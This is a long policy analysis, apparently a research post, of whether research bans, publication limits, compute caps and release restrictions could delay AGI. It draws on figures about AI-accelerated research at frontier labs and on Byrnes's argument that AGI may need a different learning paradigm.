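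*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a ban would be hard to verify even if no country were cheating. States that refuse to open their military data centres may also refuse access to classified research, so their rivals couldn't confirm that the research had stopped. Barnett, who also helped to write the MIRI treaty, sees one advantage for inspectors, which is that so few people can advance the frontier that a secret programme would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. That advantage would shrink if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. A ban would also end much of the publishing and conference-going that now shows who is working on what, so inspectors would depend more on employment records.

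*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that governments would be much less likely to run secret programmes if their leaders understood that superintelligence would kill them and their families. Carlsmith shows why that belief helps but may not be enough. In one of his examples, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country has good reason to stop if the other stops, but if neither can tell whether the other has stopped, each may continue secretly because it considers itself the safer of the two. A secret race over methods would limit how long any agreement on chips could last, and might discourage countries from signing one.

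Ruling out small projects would require a thorough search. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody anywhere is doing the forbidden research would be much more frightening than monitoring chips.

### Distributed training and automated research

Barnett thinks the ban will become harder to enforce the longer governments wait. One reason is distributed training, in which many small groups of chips in different places train one model together. Each group could be small enough to avoid monitoring even if the whole run was very large. Inspectors could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower their permitted size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but skilled developers might get around these checks. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for distributed training, and a ban that stopped new papers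 couldn't withdraw those that thousands of people have already read.

A research ban would be harder to enforce if AI systems could do AI research. Interviews and employment records can show what people are working on, but they reveal little about a model that invents and tests methods by itself. Inspectors would also have to monitor inference, which is much harder than monitoring training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government also could not prove that it had deleted such a model, because developers make many copies during training and the files of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

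Barnett presents these as ways governments could lose control, and gives no probabilities or dates. In the MIRI treaty, Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That assumption may be out of date. If Amodei is right that AI systems have greatly accelerated AI research since the summer of 2026, a treaty signed now that left those systems running would let part of that research continue. To stop that part, the treaty would have to restrict how laboratories use their finished models, some of which also serve customers.

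### Withholding publication

Secrecy is a much weaker measure than a ban because the research continues. Outsiders who would have read about a new method must discover it themselves, hire someone who knows it, or copy what they can from the finished model's answers. How long this takes depends on the method. A trick that halves training costs may leave no visible trace in the finished model, but when a model suddenly reasons much better, everyone can infer that a better method exists.

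Under a publication ban, a closed laboratory would lose only what it would have learned from others, and work on its own ideas would continue at full speed. If it discovers 90% of its useful methods itself and everyone else stopped publishing, its progress on methods would slow by 10%. At the growth rates above, its overall progress would have a slowdown factor of only 1.04. If it takes half its methods from outside, the factor rises to 1.25. Nobody has measured the share of methods that laboratories take from outside. The leading companies already publish little, so stopping them from publishing would slow them less than it would slow the companies behind them. Stopping universities and open laboratories from publishing could slow the leaders too.

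Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that a pause on giant training runs is probably counterproductive if AGI needs a very different kind of algorithm. He thinks researchers who can't enlarge their models would put more effort into finding better methods, including the methods AGI would require. He therefore asks researchers to keep relevant ideas and software off public websites and out of conferences, except where openness helps safety, and asks managers not to base pay, hiring or promotion on publications. He points out that private companies in almost every other industry publish far less than AI companies do, and gives SpaceX as an example.

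Byrnes doesn't expect this request to gain more than "a bit" of time. In the comments on his essay, he added that he isn't very confident that a pause would speed up work on methods. One commenter objected that language models help people code and do all kinds of research, so restricting them would slow the search for other methods too. Byrnes replied that he considered them ordinary productivity tools. The objection is stronger now that laboratories use AI agents for much more of their research, though Byrnes wrote in June 2026 that he basically stood by the essay.

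A legal ban on publishing would be stricter than the voluntary restraint Byrnes asks for. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests export controls, under which a researcher would need a licence to publish. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes finds it hard to imagine governments ever treating papers about small experimental models like nuclear secrets. He mentions that an earlier American attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm failed to stop its spread, and that courts struck it down as unconstitutional. Officials would also find it hardest to recognise the danger in academic papers on methods with no obvious use yet.

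Secrecy also makes AI development harder to oversee. Byrnes accepts that if a powerful new method stays secret, the public can't assess its risks and few researchers can work on making it safe. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, on the AI Futures Project's blog, argues that secrecy makes it more likely that people will lose control of AGI and that a few people will gain too much power from it.

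The MIRI treaty would keep banned research from the public but reveal controlled research to the international body, which would have to pass everything it received to both the American and Chinese governments. Carlsmith expects countries to resist this kind of sharing because each will assume that its rival is using the information in secret projects. If they refuse, nobody outside can judge whether a new system is safe enough to approve, but if they share, they give up any lead in methods and help the projects that the treaty is meant to prevent.

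### How long restraint could last

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that limited only compute could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody would build AI capable of ending the world. Both can be right, because under a fixed cap on compute, models improve from the first month as methods get better but may take years to become that dangerous.

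By the earlier estimates, a capability that now needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fit under MIRI's limit after 2.2 to 5.7 years, depending on how fast methods improve. A research ban that halved the pace of improvement would extend that to between 4.5 and 11.3 years. Even an imperfectly enforced ban could therefore keep the capability above the limit for several more years, provided AI systems did not take over the forbidden research.

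Carlsmith considers the difficulty of restricting research a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to pauses lasting decades. He still thinks governments should build the ability to restrain AI, since the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for safety research. He would want AI systems to do much of that research. A research ban would have to allow this, and inspectors would have to make sure the same systems were not also improving the next generation of AI.

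## How research and deployment depend on each other

A ban on releasing new models would eventually leave a laboratory with less money for research. At first, though, it might help the researchers, who could use the chips that customers no longer needed. A limit on frontier research would also eventually hold back products, but perhaps not for years, because most businesses don't yet use the best existing models.

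### From customers to experiments

An AI laboratory uses revenue from its models, together with investors' money, to rent or buy chips. It uses some of the chips to run experiments, which lead to a better model that customers will pay more for. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. They think it is obviously already operating at individual companies, even though AI has hardly changed national output. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown much faster.

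Current revenue pays for only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues write that laboratories' budgets come largely from investors, who expect to earn returns later. For example, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, nearly as much as the roughly $50 billion it had committed to spend on compute.

Investors would react to a limit on an AI company's releases as soon as they believed it would last, even before the company lost any sales. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion, which makes little sense unless it can keep selling better models. A short hold that everyone expects to end might not worry investors. Some also fund research without any product, and Ineffable Intelligence raised over $1 billion that way. But Anthropic now spends $1 billion on compute about every nine days, and probably no one would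 fund that indefinitely without revenue.

Turning money into chips also takes time. If a data centre opens two years after investors finance it, an investor who withdraws today reduces the number of experiments a company can run two years from now. Chips the company has already ordered would keep arriving in the meantime.

Suppose a government made every company wait an extra three months before releasing a model. Companies could still sell their old models, so at worst their revenue would run three months late. If revenue and chips both triple every year, and revenue determines how many chips a company can buy, each company would end up with 24% fewer chips than without the delay. At the AI Futures Project's research elasticity of 0.4, its research would go about 10% slower. With a one-year wait, it would have two thirds fewer chips and its research would go 36% slower. Both slowdowns are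 probably overestimates, since investors supply so much of the money, and neither would begin until the missing chips would have arrived.

### Research during a ban on customer use

A ban on all customer use would be much stricter. By the earlier estimate, the chips it freed would have let Anthropic increase its compute for research and internal use by up to 51% in the first half of 2026. At an elasticity of 0.4, a 51% increase would speed up research by 18%.

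The gain would disappear once the laboratory stopped receiving new chips, because its compute would have kept growing without the ban. The table shows when the gain would disappear if compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute does.

| New chips stop arriving | Research becomes slower than without the ban | Total research since the ban began falls behind |
|---|---|---|
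| At once | After 4 months | After 7 months |
| After one year | After 16 months | After 2 years |
| After two years | After 28 months | After about 3 years |

These figures are favourable to the laboratory because they use the highest estimate for the freed chips and assume that investors keep funding it after revenue stops. A laboratory that ran out of money would have to cut its research much sooner. But if AGI were two years away and the laboratory kept receiving new chips for one more year, even a complete ban on customer use would hardly change when AGI arrived.

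When a model's release is restricted or shelved, as OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's own researchers may still be able to use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's staff were using models like these to build the next ones.

Internal use takes compute that the company could otherwise sell. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who works with coding agents used more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. At those rates, 250 working days of use would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher, respectively. While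 chips are scarce, a company has to weigh this use against sales, and a ban on sales would leave the compute to the researchers.

Not all of the compute is available for research, though. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring can use about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. A company that kept a dangerous model for internal use would presumably need compute for monitoring too.

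### How much AI speeds up AI research

Nearly all the figures on AI-driven research are self-reported. Companies choose what to measure and publish, and outsiders can rarely check the data.

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Anthropic says Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

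Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

Even a perfect index of how much of the work Claude does wouldn't show how much faster the research goes. Fortune reported that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Research didn't become eight times faster, partly because people still had to review the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the bottleneck. Anthropic called it a textbook case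 of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster. It did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of that research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated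 that capabilities on well-defined tasks had improved between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this figure very uncertain.

METR and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems. If AI caused 80% of the rise in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, the pace would have risen to about 1.18 without AI, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18), still less than double. METR also saw results from newer models than the August report covered. Even so, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of that report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

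METR's assessment is the best evidence available, but it depends on data from Anthropic. The company had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. METR adds that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

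Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects. In informal polls, people using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had already cited METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

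A 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller one for the company. If AI made 40% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go 1.6 times as fast:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/12) ≈ 1.6

OpenAI makes a similar claim about automation. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its research organisation now records 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents for every eight hours of human work. As recently as June, the agents were doing less work than the people.

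The agents still need a lot of human help. Irtafax reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Agents rarely did high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more compute by then, so the agents don't explain all of the increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

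### Whether faster research can sustain itself

If AI research came to speed itself up without extra money, customers would matter much less to it. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster although staff and compute stay the same. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than one:

*return to research* × *research gain per point* × *points per unit of efficiency* > 1

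The return to research is the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been growing threefold a year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The last number measures how much better methods raise a model's score on the ECI. They estimate that making methods about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. The condition then becomes

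1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1, so *r* > 0.15

*r* is the gain in research productivity from each additional point of capability, and it would have to be about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers, but Anthropic's staff later reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The acceleration was therefore not self-sustaining, and the real gain was probably smaller, because they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

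The result depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still triples each year, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the estimated gain of 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold in 2026 because laboratories now use so many AI agents, and faster growth would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

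Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising. The polls at Anthropic would fit that. If productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, the gain would exceed 15% per point unless the newer model scored at least four and a half points higher. METR puts little weight on the polls, so this is mainly a reason to collect better data.

A shortage of chips for experiments or larger training runs could still stop such an acceleration. METR saw no evidence that compute, data or methods would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and has little confidence in the conclusion. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

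The dispute matters for a limit on release because a laboratory whose research needs ever more chips has to keep customers or investors paying for them, which the limit could make harder. If the laboratory can accelerate its research on the chips it already has, the limit would hardly slow progress toward AGI.

### How far businesses lag behind the models

A limit on frontier research would affect products only after companies had done all they could with existing models. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes her and cites Ramp's AI Index, which found that the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of business spending with AI model companies.

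Surveys support the view that most firms are far behind. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

Researchers outside AI have been slow too, at least with the newer tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, was then about a year old. If adoption kept rising by 20 percentage points a year, it would take another three years for agents to become as common as chatbots. It could take less time, since adoption often speeds up once a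 tool is familiar. The survey also may not represent businesses.

These results may mean that firms are slow to use models that could already help them, in which case products could improve for years without new models. Or they may mean that the models are still too unreliable for most of the firms' work, and a research limit would keep them that way. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 gives some support to the second explanation, since Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

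Some of that unreliability can be fixed without a better model. Suppose an AI agent needs 20 steps to process an insurance claim and gets each step right 95% of the time. It will complete only 36% of claims without an error. If engineers add software that catches and corrects four out of five mistakes, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent completes 82% of claims without an error. This is ordinary product engineering, and it suits tasks where a program can recognise a mistake. It helps much less with a legal argument or a business plan, where checking the answer may take as much skill as writing it.

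A reasonable guess is that most firms could get two or three years of better products from existing models, although no survey measures this directly. The few customers who provide most of AI companies' revenue would probably notice a limit sooner, because they are more likely to use the newest models heavily. AI companies' income could therefore suffer well before ordinary businesses ran out of improvements.

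Criminals also adopt new AI capabilities quickly. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects AI-generated fakes, told PYMNTS that new capabilities appear in attacks on bank call centres about three to six months after release. A research limit would stop the supply of new capabilities while banks were still buying defences against the old ones.

### Millidge's pause on AI research alone

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in September 2026 that a pause could preserve most of AI's benefits and might even increase them at first. He thinks the serious danger comes from a narrow set of uses, mainly AI research, hardware design and AI-related programming. Using AI to prove theorems, study proteins or build ordinary business software would remain legal.

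Millidge's argument depends on his view that a model is good at what its developers train it on, and that skills don't transfer very well between fields. Laboratories now spend enormous sums on training data for automated AI research and long programming tasks. If a government forbade this, they could spend the money on biology or materials science instead. He guesses that devoting a frontier model's whole budget to biology could make it 10 to 100 times as capable in that field, without increasing total compute.

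He accepts that the benefit would be temporary. General models would improve more slowly under the pause, and other fields would eventually fall behind where unrestricted research would have taken them. But he expects that, without a pause, laboratories would outbid everyone else for chips to speed up their own research, leaving scientists in other fields with little compute to use the better models.

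Cunningham and colleagues offer some indirect support. They consider it plausible that AI will accelerate first at tasks a computer can check, such as programming and optimising algorithms, and only later at the broader skills that matter for most of the economy. If so, most industries would at first lose little from stopping the acceleration.

The forbidden skills are hard to separate from the permitted ones. Millidge says his proposed pause would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large computing projects, because inspectors would have to continuously monitor the data and tasks used in each big training run. Companies could argue that practice at machine-learning research also helps a model do biology, then produce a model that can improve itself and claim it was an accident.

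Programming is again the hardest case, because the same assistant can serve both customers and AI researchers. Businesses want coding assistants that can work on a large project for days. Millidge's pause would restrict training on very long tasks that teach general strategic skills, which would rule out some of these assistants and hold back one of the most valuable commercial uses of AI. If skills transfer between fields more than he expects, even a model trained on long biology projects could become a capable AI researcher.

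He has a good answer to one part of the enforcement problem. Companies have a strong reason to evade a pause that would destroy their business, but under his pause they could stay rich by selling AI for everything else. To comply, they would still have to give up the research that might put them ahead of their rivals.

### Howard's rule for the leading laboratory

Jeremy Howard (2026), a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, suggested a simpler rule in June. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else would have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", he wrote. He also thought the rule would keep one company from gaining too much power. Howard himself doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement. He argued that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should start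 by keeping its own researchers from using that model, and he complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite.

The rule would be good for deployment, since customers would get the best model and only one company would face a restriction. It is much less likely to stop the frontier from advancing. The leader's researchers could continue with an older model or a competitor's, while every rival used the leader's best model to catch up. Once a rival had a better model, the frontier would have advanced and the restriction would pass to that rival. The old leader could then use the rival's model to overtake it.

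The Next Web reports that Anthropic is similarly cautious about one laboratory pausing alone, which would mainly change who leads. Howard's rule would go further by also giving rivals a better research tool.

The larger the leader's lead, the more it would lose under Howard's rule. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, the leader would usually have to work with AI assistants that were a few months out of date. Amodei has proposed a similar waiting period, but for every company. If one laboratory were years ahead, Howard's rule would slow the frontier much more, because rivals would need a long time to catch up even using its best model.

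A laboratory could also avoid the top rank by keeping its best model secret. Anthropic had several unreleased models by October 2026, and a public ranking would have included none of them. The rule would therefore need inspectors with access to internal models, and it would have to require companies to release their best models even when they considered them too dangerous to release.

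## What changes if AGI needs a different way of learning

Most of the estimates so far assume that AGI will be a more capable large language model. If AGI needs a different learning paradigm, a cap on training runs could hold back chatbots and coding assistants for years without delaying AGI. It might even make AGI arrive sooner. Steven Byrnes made this argument in his 2023 essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*.

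### Byrnes's six categories

Byrnes writes about "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world, which is close enough to AGI in the strict sense for his argument to apply here. He sorts the forms it could take into six categories, A to F. A and B are large language models, and A is the closest to simply making the models of 2023 larger. C is a broad category of systems that resemble language models or include them. D covers other deep neural networks, the many-layered kind behind nearly all current AI. E covers neural networks that aren't deep in this sense, such as the human brain, and F covers AI without neural networks.

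Byrnes thinks a pause on unprecedentedly large training runs is probably good if transformative AI falls under A or B, maybe good if it falls under C, and probably counterproductive otherwise. He thinks people are far from ready for powerful AI and wants it to come later, so he judges a pause mainly by whether it gains time. He gives fairly little weight to A, B and C and almost none to F. He considers E the most likely, and suspects he is the only full-time researcher on AI's catastrophic risks who does.

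His argument against a pause has three main premises:

1. The date of AGI currently depends on how soon someone finds better algorithms.
2. With those algorithms, AGI would need no more computing power than GPT-4, and perhaps far less.
3. Researchers who can't enlarge their models will put more effort into algorithms.

If algorithms are the bottleneck and AGI needs little scale, a pause would not delay AGI. It would speed AGI up only if blocked researchers turned to algorithms and put enough of their work into the ones AGI needs. Byrnes doesn't argue separately for that last condition, which is probably the weakest step in the argument.

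In the comments on the essay, he lists reasons why a pause might or might not speed up work on algorithms. Giant training runs may distract from that work. Without them, reaching the cutting edge would also cost less, so a wider range of researchers and companies could compete there, and they would have to compete on the quality of their methods. But researchers might need runs at least as large as GPT-4's to learn what works, and AI companies would have less profit to reinvest in research. He thinks the reasons to expect a speedup are probably stronger.

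Whether a cap would slow AGI also depends on its size. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If AGI needed that much compute with the right algorithm, a cap at the level of today's largest runs would not restrict its training. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty would block it, at least until methods became 20 times more efficient, which would take 2.7 years if efficiency tripled every year.

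One commenter objected that "language models will never become AGI" can mean several things. It could mean that the present recipe fails at any size, or only that predicting text is the wrong training goal and the same kind of network would succeed with a different one. In the second case, AGI might still take enormous training runs, and a cap would then delay it even if the sceptics were right about language models.

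### AGI on a gaming computer

*Foom & Doom 1* gives a fuller account of the paradigm Byrnes expects. He considers the cortex, the outer part of the brain, the main source of human intelligence. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it is more or less uniform and begins in a random state, so one learning algorithm must account for vision, language, planning and everything else it learns to do. The instructions for building a brain must also fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which they needed on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that AI researchers haven't found it.

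He guesses that a computer about as powerful as one consumer gaming graphics card could run such an algorithm, and even train it from scratch to human level. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. PaLM, a large Google model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹, roughly what GPT-2 needed. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored could do that much computation in four and a half days. To prevent this, governments would have to outlaw training runs as small as GPT-2's and find the computers running them.

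Byrnes bases the figure on his own views about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay. He acknowledges that scientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex and that their simulations are toys with no practical use. The brain proves that a general learning algorithm can exist, but people may not find one soon, and the one they find may not run well on a graphics card.

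Other safety researchers object that the first version of a new paradigm will almost certainly be inefficient. If it needed a thousand times as much compute as the version Byrnes describes, training it would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory with a large data centre could train it long before anyone could at home, but the treaty's limit would forbid this. If the method then became three times as efficient each year, training would fall below the limit in about ten months.

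Byrnes expects the change to be much more sudden than that. He thinks the new paradigm will seem irrelevant until it is nearly finished, and that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take 30 person-years of research or less. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built around language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. If he is right, a team of 30 could do it in a year, before anyone had released a product based on the new method or even used it internally. Limits on release or internal use would then take effect too late.

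Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such a system once the method was known. He also worries that campaigns against language models will help the people looking for a replacement. A researcher who wants to build something more powerful can honestly tell campaigners that he dislikes language models too, and present his own work as safer because it is more "controllable" or "robust". Byrnes says nearly everyone he can think of who does this kind of research already describes it that way, and he believes most of them are sincere.

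### The claim that language models set AGI back

Some researchers who want AGI think the success of language models has delayed it. The best-known estimate comes from François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning software Keras. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because leading laboratories had stopped publishing openly and language models had drawn attention and resources away from other ideas. In a talk that August, described in *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that language models seemed to improve at some of their weak points only because human annotators kept patching individual failures.

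In 2023, Yann LeCun similarly called large language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, and Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying they are "not a viable path" to it.

Chollet's estimate of five to ten years is hard to believe as a measure of time already lost. ChatGPT was about 18 months old when he made the estimate, so even if everyone had abandoned every other idea on the day it came out, they would have lost only 18 months. Most of the delay would have to come later, for example because a generation of students had learned only about language models. The estimate also counts what other ideas lost but leaves out the money that language models brought into AI. That money might otherwise have gone to software or property, and it paid for chips that researchers could use for something else.

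Still, if language models draw effort away from the work that AGI needs, restricting them could send some of that effort back. Byrnes worries about this same mechanism. Chollet and LeCun would presumably welcome the shift, since they want researchers to try other ideas, but a government that wanted to delay AGI would have good reason to avoid causing it.

### A new paradigm could come soon

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argues against the common inference that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb under which something is expected to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for another advance of that size. If AGI needs an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is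 16 years.

Short waits are also fairly likely. A standard form of the rule gives the chance that the next advance comes within *t* years as

*P* = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

where *T* is the time since the last one. With *T* at nine years, there is a 25% chance of an advance within three years. With *T* at 16, it takes a little over five. These match Alexander's figures. He points out that three to five years is about as long as people who expect language models to reach AGI think they will need.

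The rule is crude because it ignores what is known about the research, and its estimate depends on which advances count. AGI might need several new ideas, which would take longer. Alexander thinks the rule's estimate is more likely to be too long than too short, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems are beginning to help them. His conclusion is fairly close to Byrnes's own forecast of 5 to 25 years, which Byrnes offers with little confidence.

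Alexander and Byrnes differ on what happens after the discovery. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up. The chips now exist, so any frontier lab willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. In his account, the new paradigm starts where language models stopped and improves at the same rate.

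A cap on training runs would affect a new paradigm that needs many chips, because a laboratory that owned the chips couldn't legally use them all on one model. The cap would be useless against Byrnes's version, which needs hardly any chips. So a cap's usefulness depends on whether AGI needs a successor to language models and, if it does, how much compute that successor needs.

Alexander also argues that laboratories won't risk new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalled, he says, they would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and one of them would work. He is describing a natural limit, but a legal one might have a similar effect. If so, his argument gives some support to Byrnes's fear that a cap would start the search for new paradigms early. But a company under a cap could instead lobby for a higher limit.

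### Whether language models would help

The two paths may not be separate. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at an Axios event in December 2025 that scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key component of AGI. He thinks AGI may also need one or two more breakthroughs. That would put AGI in Byrnes's category C, where a cap delays one part of the system even if it doesn't affect the rest.

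Language models might also find the missing idea. One commenter on Byrnes's essay expected a highly automated process to try millions of possibilities, drawing on all published papers and code. METR's findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that language models are ordinary productivity tools, at least for research on language models. AI might not help as much with a theory of the cortex, because researchers there have no well-established benchmark for testing ideas.

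If language models do speed up the search, a cap would slow it by holding back better assistants, though researchers would keep the existing ones. If blocked researchers who switched to the other paradigm made work on it 1.25 times as fast, and better assistants would have done the same without a cap, the two effects would cancel out.

### Where blocked researchers would go

There are good reasons to doubt that researchers stopped by a cap would move to the right idea. A company whose training runs were capped would still have customers who want a better language model. Improvements the cap doesn't restrict, such as better data and longer reasoning, use skills the company's staff already have and are likely to produce results within months. A theory of the cortex might never work, and few engineers who train language models know much neuroscience.

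The researchers would therefore put more effort into algorithms, as Byrnes predicts, but mostly into algorithms for language models (A, B and C in his terms). That could make the cap stop working sooner if AGI lies in A, B or C, but might make little difference if it lies in D or E.

Byrnes himself gives another reason to expect a small effect. When a commenter said that many researchers were already looking for new algorithms, he replied that such ideas don't appear as soon as people look for them. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, an efficient way to combine uncertain evidence, in 1982, and Byrnes sees no reason someone couldn't have found it in 1962. AI researchers have also known for decades that people plan flexibly at several levels of detail, but have never got this to work well in machines. If important ideas come this unpredictably, having more people look for them may help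 only a little.

The AI Futures Project assumes that a hundredfold increase in staff triples research effort. On that assumption, making research on another paradigm 1.25 times as fast would take about 2.5 times as many researchers, and doubling its speed would take 18 times as many. The 2.5-fold increase seems possible, since few people work on any one alternative and the leading laboratories employ thousands. But the assumption is about laboratories that depend heavily on chips, and extra people might matter more in a small field that needs mainly ideas.

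No study has measured how many researchers switch to a different paradigm when they can't scale up. Byrnes's conclusion that a pause would be counterproductive outside C depends on a guess about this number.

### What surveys and benchmarks show

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. By contrast, Byrnes's impression is that more than 95% of specialists in AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

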